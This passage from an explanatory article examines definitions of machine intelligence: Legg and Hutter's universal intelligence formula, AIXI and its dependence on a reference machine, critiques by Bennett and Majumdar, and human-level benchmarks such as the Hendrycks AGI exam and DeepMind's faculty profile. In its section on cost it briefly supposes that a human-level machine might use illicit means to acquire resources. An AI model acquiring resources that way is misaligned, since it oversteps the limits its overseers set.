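Chen and colleagues could answer that moving a body isn't a cognitive task, or that "almost all" tasks allows a few exceptions. Either answer requires deciding which human abilities count, which the definition doesn't settle. Catching a ball, for example, takes prediction and quick judgement as well as muscles. *Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post about the article, describes human-level intelligence as a "complicated grab bag of abilities", so that the answer to the article's question is yes in one sense and no in another. Chen and colleagues could openly accept a human standard, in which case asking for bodily skills is no more biased than asking for conversation. If they want a standard that would be fair to the alien, they need a way to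 choose tasks that doesn't start from what people happen to be able to do.

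## Can a formula define intelligence without mentioning humans?

A definition of intelligence can avoid choosing tasks by what people can do by including every task that a computer could set and weighting each one by a mathematical rule. Legg and Hutter (2007) tried this in *Universal Intelligence*, where they turned their summary of intelligence, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, into a formula. They wanted a measure that would work for a person, a dog, a fly or a chatbot. An IQ score can't do that because it only gives someone's position within a group of people.

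### Agents, environments and rewards

The formula describes an exchange between an agent, written π, and an environment, written μ. In each round, the agent chooses an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. The agent is a rule that gives the probability of each possible action, given everything that has happened so far. The environment is a similar rule for observations and rewards. Neither rule specifies a mechanism, so the agent could be a program or a person pressing buttons.

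Legg and Hutter give the example of a game with two 50-cent coins. In each round the player guesses how many heads the toss will produce, and keeps the coins if the guess is right. The guesses are the actions, the fallen coins are the observation, and the dollar is the reward. With fair coins, the best policy is to guess one head every time, which wins half the rounds. If the coins are heavily biased, an intelligent player will notice after a while and change the guess.

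Legg and Hutter use reward in place of the instructions given in a human test, because they couldn't assume that every agent understands language. They borrowed the method from animal trainers, who reward the behaviour they want. The agent's goal is always to collect as much reward as possible, but what earns reward depends on the environment. One environment might reward winning at chess and another solving a maze.

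When agents are scored by adding up their rewards, their ranking can depend on how many rounds are counted. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 in every round, while another spends 80 rounds exploring, at an average of 0.2, and then earns 1.0 in every round. After 100 rounds the first agent has about 90 and the second has 36. After 1,000 rounds the totals are about 900 and 936. A common remedy is to discount later rewards at a fixed rate, but somebody has to choose the rate, and Legg and Hutter wanted a definition with no such setting. They admit only environments whose rewards can never total more than 1. For example, an environment could offer at most 1/2 in the first round, 1/4 in the second, 1/8 in the third and so on. The trade-off between early and late rewards remains, but each environment now determines it.

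The agent's value in an environment, written *V*(π, μ), is its expected total reward there, which is the average over all the ways the exchange might go, weighted by their probabilities.

### Why simple environments count for more

To get a single score, Legg and Hutter have to combine the agent's values in infinitely many environments. They can't weight the environments equally, because any fixed positive weight added up infinitely often gives an infinite total. To decide which environments count for more, they use Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence.

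They argue that intelligence tests already reward people for choosing the simplest rule that fits. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, almost everyone answers 10. But the formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 also produces those four numbers, and it gives 58 as the fifth. The test-setter marks 10 as correct because "add two each time" is simpler.

A preference for simple explanations is sensible, but it can still lead to a bad outcome. In another of Legg and Hutter's examples, a stranger lays out twenty ten-dollar notes, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or no?" The player wins the note by saying yes and loses it by saying no. By the thirteenth note any intelligent player is saying yes, and the stranger, who planned this from the start, shoots the player for that answer. A less intelligent player who hadn't noticed the pattern might have said no and survived. Legg and Hutter conclude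 that a measure of intelligence should reward the use of Occam's razor on average, though not in every case, so they give simple environments more weight.

They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, written *K*. The complexity of a string of symbols is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that prints it on some fixed computer, called the reference machine. A trillion zeros have low complexity, because a short loop prints them. A trillion random digits almost certainly have high complexity, because no program much shorter than the digits themselves will do. The complexity of an environment is the length of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, since a bit has two possible values, so an environment of complexity *K* has weight 2^(−*K*). The universal intelligence of an agent is then

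Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−*K*(μ)) × *V*(π, μ)

where Σ means adding up over every environment that a computer could simulate. The weights total at most 1, so the score lies between 0 and 1.

The formula ranks some simple cases as one would hope. An agent that acts at random scores low because it misses every pattern. A basic learner, which records which action has brought the most reward after each observation, scores higher. Deep Blue scores below the basic learner because it can't exploit even a trivial pattern outside chess, and the formula gives chess little weight. If describing chess with an opponent took 1,000 bits, perfect play would add at most 2^(−1000), or about 10^(−301), to the score.

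Medicine, law and conversation would take far more than 1,000 bits to describe, so they count for even less than chess. The weights have a finite total, so some finite list of the simplest environments accounts for 99.9% of it. On most reference machines, these environments would be tiny puzzles. Legg and Hutter wonder whether humans would score much higher than some learning algorithms, since much of the human brain is specialised for the senses. Such a result would fit badly with Wang's requirement that a definition stay close to common usage.

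The weights also depend on an appeal to Occam's razor. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects that appeal, though it approves of measuring performance across a wide range of environments. Even if people prefer simple explanations, a critic can ask why a task should matter more because its description is short.

### Why nobody can compute the score

Finding the exact complexity of an environment means finding the shortest program that describes it. One could list all programs in order of length and run them, but some would run for ever, and Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can identify all of those in advance. A short program that is still running might eventually produce the right description. Any program that works gives an upper limit on *K*, but no general method can prove that it is the shortest. The sum also has infinitely many terms,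 and each environment can go on for ever.

Legg and Hutter accept this because they are offering a definition, not a test. They compare it with the mathematical definition of a random sequence, one with no pattern that a computer could exploit. Nobody can check a sequence for every possible pattern, so statisticians check for many common ones. But somebody could construct a sequence that follows a rule and still passes all those checks, so passing them doesn't define randomness.

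A practical test would try the agent in a sample of environments and weight the results. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) develops a version of this test. It describes the measure as "only asymptotically computable", so a computer can produce estimates that approach the true score but can't determine how close they are.

The agent with the highest possible score is called AIXI. It considers every computable environment that fits its experience so far, weights each by 2^(−*K*), and takes the action with the highest expected reward. AIXI is uncomputable for the same reason as the score, but Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, point out that an ordinary program can come arbitrarily close to its score. The program needs only a table of what AIXI would do in a finite number of early rounds, because later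 rewards contribute very little. That program is Block's look-up machine with different entries. Legg and Hutter had already said that they are happy to call a gigantic table intelligent if it really does succeed across a huge range of environments.

### A worked example

Two environments and two agents are enough to show the dependence on a reference machine. Suppose agent P scores 0.9 in environment A and 0.1 in environment B, and agent Q scores the reverse. On the first reference machine, the shortest description of A takes 2 bits and the shortest description of B takes 5. On the second, A takes 5 bits and B takes 2.

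| Reference machine | Weight of A | Weight of B | P's score | Q's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1/4 | 1/32 | 0.225 + 0.003 ≈ 0.228 | 0.025 + 0.028 ≈ 0.053 |
| Second | 1/32 | 1/4 | 0.028 + 0.025 ≈ 0.053 | 0.003 + 0.225 ≈ 0.228 |

P is more than four times as intelligent as Q on the first machine, and the reverse is true on the second, although neither agent has changed. If A were a word game and B a number game, the first machine might have a built-in dictionary and the second might have built-in arithmetic.

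The invariance theorem gives only weak protection against such changes in ranking. Any general-purpose computer can run programs written for another if it first loads an interpreter, a program that translates between them. Changing the reference machine therefore can't lengthen any description by more than the length of the interpreter. But if descriptions can grow or shrink by even 3 bits, as in the example, each weight can change by a factor of 8 either way, and the theorem guarantees that P stays ahead only if P's score was more than 64 times Q's. An interpreter for an ordinary programming language takes many thousands of bits, so for scores between 0 and 1 the theorem guarantees almost nothing about the ranking.

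Legg and Hutter admitted that changing the reference machine can change how agents rank. They expected the effect to be small for highly intelligent agents as long as the machines were simple, and they found that the order of their basic examples wasn't very sensitive to natural choices of machine.

### How far the reference machine can move the scores

Eight years later, Hutter and Jan Leike proved that the effect has almost no limit. They use a slightly different version of the formula, which discounts later rewards, and call the resulting score "entirely subjective". One short proof defines an environment that gives no reward forever (which they call hell) if the agent's first action is the same as AIXI's, and full reward forever (heaven) if it is anything else. They then choose a reference machine on which this environment has such a short description that it carries 99.9% of the weight.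 AIXI, the most intelligent agent on the original machine, now scores at most 0.001, and any agent that starts with a different action scores at least 0.999.

Another of Leike and Hutter's constructions changes the machine inside AIXI and leaves the measure alone. For any policy that a computer can carry out, however foolish, they build a machine on which the most probable environment behaves normally while the agent follows that policy, but permanently stops all reward as soon as it deviates. They call this a dogmatic prior. AIXI with this prior follows the policy unless it expects almost no reward from doing so, and because it never deviates, it never learns that deviating would go unpunished. If the task is to predict a string of ones and zeros and the policy gets a third of them right, AIXI will keep getting a third right, though it could get half right by tossing a coin. On a measure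 built in the same way, the policy "do nothing" can score arbitrarily close to the maximum.

None of this happens when a system only has to predict, because changing the reference machine then adds at most a fixed number of extra mistakes, however long the sequence. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) extends this result to trained predictors. When the machine changes, the guarantee on their average performance keeps the same form but has different constants. A predictor sees the next symbol whether or not it guessed correctly, so the evidence gradually overwhelms a bad starting assumption. But an agent sees only the results of its own actions, so it may never try the action that would correct its assumption, and it may be unable to undo a mistake.

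Nobody has managed to define a "natural" machine, so the contrived machines in these proofs cannot yet be excluded as unnatural. Markus Müller proposed letting every machine simulate every other and favouring those that the others can simulate with short interpreters, but the calculation has no stable answer. Another idea is to require short interpreters to and from some standard machine, but *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes that this "just pushes the choice" back to the standard machine. Requiring a short interpreter in only one direction would not be much of a safeguard either. By Leike and Hutter's figures, a dogmatic machine with a threshold of one in a thousand needs only about ten extra bits to run the original machine's programs.

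These results show what can happen, so they don't prove that two sensible machines would rank, say, a chess program and a human child differently. They do prove that the formula defines a separate scale for each machine. Choosing between the scales requires judging which environments should count as simple, which the mathematics doesn't determine.

### A reference machine made from human culture

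In *Artificiality's First Exam*, Hernández-Orallo (2026) makes that judgement openly by using an LLM as the reference machine. In 1998 he and a colleague had published the C-test, a set of letter series graded by their complexity on a very simple computer. A typical item was a, d, g, j, with the answer m. Because *K* is uncomputable, the test used Leonid Levin's measure, which adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length. A program that runs for ever then has an infinite value, so the search can stop.

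In the new version, programs are prompts in ordinary language, and a prompt counts as longer the less probable its words are under the LLM. "The kings and queens of England" is a short program because the model can supply the names, which a program for a bare computer would have to spell out. Hernández-Orallo gave the test to twelve LLMs. Their performance fell as the calculated difficulty rose (correlation −0.79), and their ability scores correlated at 0.76 with a general index of AI capability from the research group Epoch AI. He could also produce problems, with checked answers, that were too hard for the strongest of the twelve.

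So the approach can grade problems that no person or machine has solved, which a test calibrated on human scores can't do. But it still depends on human culture. Hernández-Orallo describes the method as "fixing the representations to human culture", and English kings are simple only for a machine trained on text that mentions them often. The test also measures only prediction, because it consists of series to continue. Legg and Hutter had criticised the original C-test for this, arguing that success in the real world takes more than being "an insightful spectator".

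### Does the substrate come back in?

Bennett (2023), in *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence*, thinks the trouble with AIXI comes from a deeper mistake, the idea that software can be intelligent at all. Let *f*₁ be a program, *f*₂ the interpreter that runs it, and *f*₃ the world in which it pursues its goals. The result is *f*₃(*f*₂(*f*₁)), so the program's success depends on the interpreter, and any claim about the program alone is subjective. Bennett calls the idea of a software mind acting through hardware "computational dualism" because it resembles Descartes's belief that an immaterial mind moved the body through the pineal gland. If he is right, a definition of intelligence cannot ignore what a system is made of, because the hardware serves as the interpreter.

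Bennett's premise is correct, since the same string of bits can be an instruction to add on one chip and an instruction to stop on another. But Legg and Hutter score behavior, not programs. Their π is a rule that maps a history to an action, which corresponds to *f*₂(*f*₁), the program and its interpreter together. Two computers that always choose the same actions get the same score, whatever their hardware or code. The interpreter that creates a problem for the formula is the reference machine, which is used to measure the environments and needn't have anything to do with how the agent works.

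The definition depends on the choice of reference machine, which is a choice of language for describing environments rather than of physical substrate. A given environment would have the same complexity whatever material engineers built the machine from. The definition therefore favors neither brains nor silicon, but it does favor some ways of describing the world over others.

Hardware does matter when time is short. *Intelligence as Computation* (2024) argues that digital, analog and quantum computers have the same power in principle but contribute differently to intelligence. In Legg and Hutter's formula, the environment waits for each action, but a self-driving car has to react before it hits a pedestrian. The same driving program may brake in time on one computer and too late on another, so Bennett's advice to consider the whole system is sound here. A tester can follow it by testing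 the car instead of the code.

Bennett also offers an alternative that he considers objective. He treats mind, body and world as parts of one system, and defines a task by a set of inputs and the outputs that count as correct. When several policies fit the examples seen so far, the system should choose the "weakest", the one that rules out the fewest possibilities. He argues that no other way of choosing lets it learn from fewer examples. He assumes that all tasks are equally likely because otherwise, he says, the environment would be making value judgements about goals.

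Equal likelihood is not entirely neutral, because it depends on how one divides up the possibilities. Someone whose only words for the weather are "wet" and "dry" would give dry weather a probability of one half, while someone who distinguishes rain, snow, hail and dry would give it a quarter. Bennett's tasks are built from a similar vocabulary, part of what he calls an abstraction layer. He states his limit on intelligence for a fixed layer, and adds that the best possible vocabulary is out of reach for any system that people could build. His definition therefore depends on the choice of vocabulary, much as Legg and Hutter's depends on the choice of reference machine.

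### No free lunch

Giving every possibility the same weight has another drawback, described by the no-free-lunch theorem. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, prove a version of the theorem by counting. Suppose an unknown function maps each whole number from 0 to 18 to a whole number in that range. A learner has seen that it maps 4, 8 and 11 to themselves, and must predict the output for 0.

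Most people would answer 0, but 19¹⁶ functions (about 288 quintillion) fit the three examples, and exactly one nineteenth of them give each possible answer. One of them takes the remainder when *x* + (*x* − 4)(*x* − 8)(*x* − 11) is divided by 19, and it gives 9. If every function is equally likely, no method of guessing does better than chance.

Experience can't supply the missing preference by itself. Ebtekar and his co-authors imagine a population of creatures, each born with one function. A creature survives each day only if its function gives the right answer. After three days, every survivor is right about 4, 8 and 11. If the original population contained all the functions in equal numbers, only one survivor in nineteen will get through the fourth day. They suggest that selection works in nature because the functions don't start out in equal numbers. Molecules form simple mechanisms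 more often than complicated ones, so the functions that simple mechanisms can carry out are common from the start.

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) uses the theorem to argue against definitions of AGI that claim true generality, since no single method is best for every problem. Legg and Hutter answered a similar objection in 2007 by saying that the theorem doesn't apply to their definition, because they don't weight all environments equally. They are right, because the theorem averages over a collection in which nearly every function has no pattern, and an agent isn't defective for failing to learn a pattern that doesn't exist. It can still do well across the enormous variety of problems that do have patterns.

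But anyone who departs from equal weights has to defend the weights they choose. Ebtekar and colleagues concede that an appeal to simplicity isn't enough, since a suitable description language can make almost anything simple. They propose to measure how accessible something is from an "information vantage point", which includes everything the learner already has. For example, the text of *Hamlet* is long, but a reader who knows the play can identify it from the words "Text of Hamlet". They prove that, from a given vantage point, their ideal learner can do much worse than a rival only if the rival's code already contains information about the data. The ideal learner is uncomputable, and it depends on the vantage point chosen.

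### General at which tasks?

Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, applies the same reasoning to the term "AGI". He defines it by nine conditions, including breadth, transfer from one task to another, robustness, and the ability to judge one's own chances of success. An agent satisfies these conditions relative to a family of tasks, a distribution that sets how often each task comes up, a measure of performance, and a budget of resources such as computing time. He argues that calling a system "AGI" has no definite meaning until someone specifies all four.

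His proof that generality is relative needs only one task that the agent does well and one that it does badly. The agent can pass if the task distribution contains only the first, but it fails if the distribution contains only the second. A related theorem covers an agent that must meet a standard under every possible distribution. One of those distributions contains only the agent's worst task, so its guaranteed performance is its performance on that task. Both proofs are valid, but they rely on extreme cases. Nobody would call a single task a test of generality, and the proofs don't show how much an agent's results would differ between two broad and reasonable distributions.

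*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) remarks that nobody would want to ride in a car driven by AIXI, which starts out knowing nothing about Earth, but that Google's driving system would do worse than AIXI in environments unrelated to driving. A passenger and a mathematician could therefore rank the two systems in opposite orders, and each would be right about the tasks they had in mind.

In his second main result, Majumdar claims that generality is fragile because arbitrarily small shifts in the task distribution can destroy it, provided the agent fails at least one task. The proof moves some of the weight onto such a task until the agent fails too often. But the proof works only if the amount moved is larger than the failure rate that the definition tolerates, so "arbitrarily small" is an overstatement. Suppose an agent fails 2% of tasks under a definition that allows 10%. Moving 8%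 of the weight onto a task it always fails raises its failure rate to 9.8%, which is still within the limit. Moving 9% raises the rate to 10.8%, and the agent no longer qualifies. Only an agent already at the limit can lose its status through an arbitrarily small shift.

His theorem on robustness has a similar error. It is meant to show that a guarantee fails whenever some disturbance, such as rewording the questions, harms the agent on any noticeable share of tasks. But the last step of the proof works only if the definition allows no failures. If the definition allows failure on 5% of tasks and the disturbance harms the agent on 1%, the guarantee still holds.

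With these corrections, Majumdar's results still rule out the absolute claim that a system is general regardless of what the tasks are and how often each comes up. They don't rule out a relative claim, such as that a system completes at least 90% of a stated collection of office tasks within an hour each. Such a claim can include a safety margin, as in the 2% example, which indicates how much the mix of tasks may change before somebody has to check again. Majumdar calls AGI timelines "category errors", but that applies only to forecasts that don't specify their tasks, because a forecast with stated tasks and a stated pass mark can turn out true or false.

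### Wolfram on computation and intelligence

Stephen Wolfram, the creator of Mathematica, doubts that there is anything special for a formula to measure. Wolfram (2015), in *Stephen Wolfram Q&A*, observes that machines have passed almost every test proposed as a sign of human intelligence, usually by quite different methods, and that asking how to get "all of intelligence" is meaningless until somebody defines the word. Wolfram (2016), in *AI & The Future Of Civilization*, argues that there is no "bright line" between brains and things that merely compute, because very different systems carry out equally sophisticated computations. He had once assumed that some special mechanism made brains far more capable. He now finds the saying that the weather has a mind of its own less silly than it sounds, since a cloud takes in heat and produces movements of air, much as a brain takes in signals and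 produces actions. In his view, people are set apart by their history and the goals that come from it.

Wolfram's practical evidence is the question-answering system Wolfram|Alpha. He had expected to have to build something like a brain first and then teach it, but the system worked with ordinary computational techniques. This is good evidence that answering factual questions doesn't require a brain-like machine, but weaker evidence about intelligence in general, as Deep Blue's success was.

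Legg and Hutter's formula suggests a reply to the comparison with the weather. Two systems can be equally good at computing in principle and still differ greatly in what they achieve. If an environment rewarded a cloud for drifting left, the cloud would still drift with the wind, no matter how many rewards it received. A rat would learn to turn left within a few trials. The cloud would score about as badly as an agent that acts at random, however complex the motion of its air.

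This may depend on what counts as the cloud's action. With a complicated enough codebook, an observer could translate the swirls of a cloud into winning chess moves. But the observer would have to work out the moves to write the codebook, so the observer would be the one playing chess. Block raised this difficulty with the example of the economy of Bolivia. The reasonable answer is to fix the code before the game starts, in which case the cloud would lose.

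Wolfram is still right that there is no sharp line. Legg and Hutter's scale runs from random action up to AIXI without marking where intelligence begins, so someone would have to choose any pass mark. But a difference can be large without having a boundary. People can tell hot water from cold even though no particular temperature separates them.

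## What does "human-level" compare a machine with?

Anyone who calls a machine "human-level" is comparing it with particular people doing particular tasks, under particular conditions and for a particular wage. People differ enormously, and even one person does better with a calculator or an extra hour. Yet many definitions of AGI use the human level as a fixed point on the scale of intelligence. Writers often don't specify the people, tasks, conditions or wage, although test results and forecasts both depend on them.

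### Which human?

The median person can't translate Finnish or remove an appendix, so a machine that only matched the median person could be useless as a translator or a surgeon. It might still meet the standard that Genewein and colleagues set for AGI. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which reports a 2019 survey of AI researchers, uses a higher standard, the "median human paid to do that task". The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) uses a higher one still, the 90th-percentile professional. A question on the forecasting site Metaculus requires the machine to outscore at least two of three graduate students in a two-hour exam. The students are from leading research universities and study physics, mathematics and computer science.

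Test designers can also take the best result from several people. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of how well AI systems design research experiments, had at least two experts attempt each task and used only the best attempt as the "expert baseline". Such a baseline gets harder to beat as more experts take part. A machine exactly as good as a typical expert would have one chance in two of beating a single expert, one in three of beating the better of two, and one in eleven of beating the best of ten. The baseline is also a composite, because the best attempts at different tasks may come from different people.

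The most demanding comparison is with all human workers together. Nobody can do every job, so a machine that did each one as well as the people who do it now would be far more capable than any individual. No human would meet a definition of "human-level" that required equalling the best person at everything.

If a machine must meet even a modest human standard in every skill, the first "human-level" machine is likely to be superhuman in most respects. AI Impacts' *Human-Level AI* (2014) points out that a machine will probably pass people in some skills long before others, so by the time it catches up in the last one, it will be far ahead in many of the rest. An alternative is to require only that the machine be competitive with a person overall, with some skills above the human level and some below. But companies already pay more for certain machines than for a worker, and AI Impacts remarks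 that a microscope might be superhuman in that sense.

### Tasks, tools, time and money

Suppose machines replaced every hairdresser by giving slightly worse haircuts for much less money. AI Impacts uses this example to show that matching a human is hard to define. If the machines don't count as human-level, AI could replace everyone without ever reaching human level. If they do count, because customers prefer them at the price, many older machines count too.

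Requiring a machine to do every task is also too strict, because AI would never reach the human level as long as a few diners insisted on human waiters. One remedy is to allow some failures, but the details matter. The 2019 survey required more than 90% of all economically relevant tasks, while the Forecasting Research Institute requires at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks within every occupation that is mainly non-physical. In an economy with 100 such occupations of ten tasks each, a machine could fail at every task in nine occupations and still meet the first standard, but to meet the second it could fail at no more than one task in each.

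The conditions under which people work can raise or lower the standard. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) uses human results from RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks on which people had eight hours to get the best score they could. The pass mark for a machine is the average score of the people who spent between seven and nine hours. Those people could use AI tools, which may have raised their scores, so the machine is partly being compared with humans working with AI. The experts in *TasteVal* had the same AI coding assistant as the systems under test, but they couldn't use AI to design experiments or interpret results.

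People, like models, can also underperform when they lack enough time, suitable tools or a reason to try hard. For this reason, *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI systems' chemical and biological abilities, requires developers who give a human baseline to state how long people had and what resources they could use. If a developer gives a tired volunteer ten minutes and no internet access, a machine can easily outscore that baseline.

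Human performance also improves as people get better tools, so the standard in a definition without a date rises over time. The 2019 survey specified workers of that year, and the Forecasting Research Institute specifies human performance in 2025.

The comparison also depends on cost. A machine that reproduced one person's work for ten billion dollars a year would be human-level in one sense but commercially worthless. AI Impacts therefore distinguishes "human-level at any cost" from "human-level at human cost". Human-level at human cost is the relevant idea for predicting what will happen to jobs, while human-level at any cost matters more for predicting how people will react to such a machine, or whether it might use illicit means to acquire resources. The Forecasting Research Institute takes a middle position, allowing a system to cost up to five times as much as equivalent human labour.

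### An exam for machines

In October 2025, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and 32 co-authors tried to make the comparison exact. *A Definition of AGI* defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a "well-educated adult". They mean a single adult, not the combined knowledge of all well-educated adults. They leave out physical skills because they want to measure the mind rather than its sensors or limbs.

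To turn this into an exam, they use the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of mental abilities that psychologists derived from about a century of test results. From it they take ten broad domains and give each one 10% of the total. Within the domains are narrower abilities with their own weights. An examiner might ask a system to summarise the end of a novel draft that it saw the day before (memory storage), or to describe Napoleon's strategy in his South African campaign, which never happened (memory retrieval, where the danger is inventing an answer). In the paper's current version, OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-5 have these scores:

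| Domain, out of 10% | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

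As of August 2026, the definition's website still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, so the table doesn't cover later systems. The method also caps the score in each domain. GPT-5 already had full marks in mathematics, so no later advance in mathematics, however large, could raise its total.

The standard is also higher than the phrase "well-educated adult" suggests. The sample questions cover topics such as the shape of a sulfur tetrafluoride molecule, the role of Iran's Guardian Council and the use of contrapposto in ancient sculpture. Hendrycks and his co-authors explain that a score of 100% represents a "highly proficient" person who has mastered everything in the exam, not just someone with a degree. Most graduates would probably score below 100%, which is odd for a test meant to define general intelligence by human example.

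### Adding up the scores

A total score depends on how the domain scores are combined. Suppose system A scores ten out of ten in nine of the ten domains and zero in the tenth, while system B scores nine out of ten in every domain.

| Rule | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Add up all the points | 90 | 90 |
| Take the score in the weakest domain | 0 | 9 |
| Count the domains with full marks | 9 | 0 |

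The systems are equal under the first rule, B is far ahead under the second, and A is far ahead under the third. The best rule depends on how the abilities work together. If a job needs all ten, as driving needs both sight and steering, A can't do it and the weakest domain matters most. If the jobs are separate and a customer can use another system for the tenth, A may be the better purchase.

Hendrycks and his co-authors add up the points, but they warn that a system with a total of 90% and no long-term memory storage would have a kind of amnesia that severely limited it. They recommend publishing the ten separate scores along with the total. They also compare a mind to an engine held back by its worst component. Taken literally, that comparison supports the second rule. But that rule would give both GPT-4 and GPT-5 a score of zero, because neither could store new long-term memories, and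 it would miss GPT-5's improvement in seven of the ten domains.

The weights matter as much as the rule. GPT-5 has 29 of the 30 points for knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics (97%), but 28 of the 70 points for everything else (40%). A critic who thinks exams overrate book learning could give the first three domains less weight and bring the total of 57% down towards 40%, while giving them more weight would raise it. Hendrycks and his co-authors chose equal weights to emphasise breadth and accept that other weights could be reasonable.

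These choices don't affect whether a system qualifies as AGI under their definition, because a qualifying system has full marks in every area and so scores 100% under any rule or set of weights. But they affect claims about how close a system is to AGI, such as the claim that GPT-5 was a little over halfway there.

### A profile in place of a score

Google DeepMind's earlier Levels of AGI framework named stages on a grid of performance against generality but left open how to measure where a system falls. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) proposes a procedure for this, based on ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine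 the basic ones.

Their procedure has three stages:

1. Test the system on many tasks for each faculty. The tasks should be held out, meaning that the developers keep them private so that no system can have met the answers in training, and an independent party should check them.
2. Give the same tasks to a large, demographically representative sample of adults who have completed at least upper secondary education, with the same instructions and the same tools.
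3. Work out what percentage of those people the system outperforms in each faculty, and report the ten results as a profile.

The human sample is the main advance on the October 2025 exam, since Burnell and colleagues complain that earlier efforts lack robust comparisons with people. It also makes the standard less dependent on the well educated. But the paper profiles only hypothetical systems, because good tests don't yet exist for many of the faculties on its list. Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced the framework in *Measuring progress toward AGI* and opened a contest to design tests for the five faculties with the largest gaps in testing: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition.

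A profile avoids combining scores into a total, but anyone who wants a pass mark still has to choose one. Burnell and colleagues describe a system that scores above the human median in all ten faculties as able to match at least half of the sample. That is true for each faculty separately, but far fewer than half of the people may be above the median in all ten. The share would be one in 1,024 if the ten scores were unrelated, and half if they rose and fell together perfectly. People's scores on different mental tests do tend to rise together, though imperfectly, so the real share is somewhere between.

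Percentiles also distort the size of differences. Nearly everybody can recognise a cup, so a system that makes one more mistake in a hundred than most people might rank near the bottom of the sample. A system slightly better than every person at arithmetic and one a billion times faster would both rank at the top.

The two frameworks also differ over tools. Much of what users get from an AI product comes from its harness, the software around a model that feeds it inputs, stores its notes and carries out its actions. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including its built-in tools, because users never interact with the model alone. They accept the awkward consequence that improving the harness makes the model more intelligent, much as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. Hendrycks and his co-authors regard some of these aids as "capability contortions"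 that hide a weakness. For example, a system that searches a database for facts may seem to have a good memory. Examiners using different frameworks could therefore give the same product very different marks for memory.

### Do human abilities describe machines?

Both frameworks take their lists from research on people. Psychologists found the abilities in the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory by factor analysis. They gave many tests to many people and looked for tests on which the same people tended to do well. If people who are good at repeating lists of digits are usually good at repeating lists of words, the two tests may draw on a common ability, and the analysis represents it as a single factor. A factor is therefore a summary of how people differ, based on their test scores rather than on observations of their brains.

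Such patterns can disappear in a different population. In a primary school, taller children tend to read better because they are older, but among adults height barely predicts reading ability. Human test scores may correlate partly because people share a brain design and a long childhood, neither of which LLMs have. Someone who can solve calculus problems can almost always remember a conversation from the day before, but GPT-5 had full marks for mathematics and none for storing new memories.

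Some evidence suggests that machine abilities are correlated too. *A Definition of AGI* cites Ilić and Gignac (2024) and Ren and colleagues (2024), who found that the capabilities of various AI systems correlate strongly with the amount of computing used in their initial training. But the same result would appear if bigger models were better at most of what their training covered, so it doesn't show that machine abilities divide into the same groups as human abilities.

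Burnell and colleagues think it likely that some aspects of human cognition won't be relevant to artificial systems, and that those systems will have abilities people lack. Language models take in text directly, while a person has to see it, hear it or feel it in braille. The DeepMind framework also treats memory as one faculty instead of making the usual division into short-term and long-term memory, on the grounds that these are mechanisms of the human brain. Hendrycks and his co-authors build that division into their exam, where working memory, storage and retrieval account for 30% of the total.

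The two lists also disagree in other ways, although both are presented as based on the same science of human cognition. Mathematics makes up a tenth of the Hendrycks exam but isn't a separate faculty in the DeepMind framework. Planning is worth 1% of the exam, while in the framework it is one of the main parts of executive functions. The science evidently leaves a good deal of freedom in choosing what to list.

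A list of human abilities can still be a useful checklist for machines. A system that can't recall last week's instructions has a real limitation, whether or not "long-term memory storage" is a natural division of its workings. But we can't assume that a few sample questions reveal a broad ability in a machine. A psychologist can infer a good deal about the rest of a person's verbal ability from a short vocabulary test, because decades of data connect the two. With a machine, an examiner has to test much more of the ability directly. Hendrycks and his co-authors partly address this by recommending reworded questions and by treating success on any particular set of questions as necessary but not sufficient.

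### How the wording moves forecasts

The choices behind "human-level" also affect predictions of when it will arrive. The clearest evidence comes from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025), which reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents when unaided machines would be able to do "every task better and more cheaply than human workers", and others when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply. Both groups were told to consider feasibility, not adoption, and to ignore cases in which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury.

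The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of machines doing all tasks by 2047 and all occupations by 2116, 69 years later. The gap was also more than sixty years in the 2016 and 2022 rounds. Yet an occupation seems to consist of tasks, so machines that could do every task should be able to do every occupation, or very nearly.

Grace and colleagues don't know why. Only the task question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before answering the occupation question, people had thought about truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and had named a job they expected to be among the last to be automated. Thinking about real jobs may have made full automation seem harder. In the 2024 preprint, Grace and colleagues also suggested that people may think of physical work when they read "occupation" but not "task", and that respondents may have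 answered the occupation question as if it were about adoption, despite the instructions.

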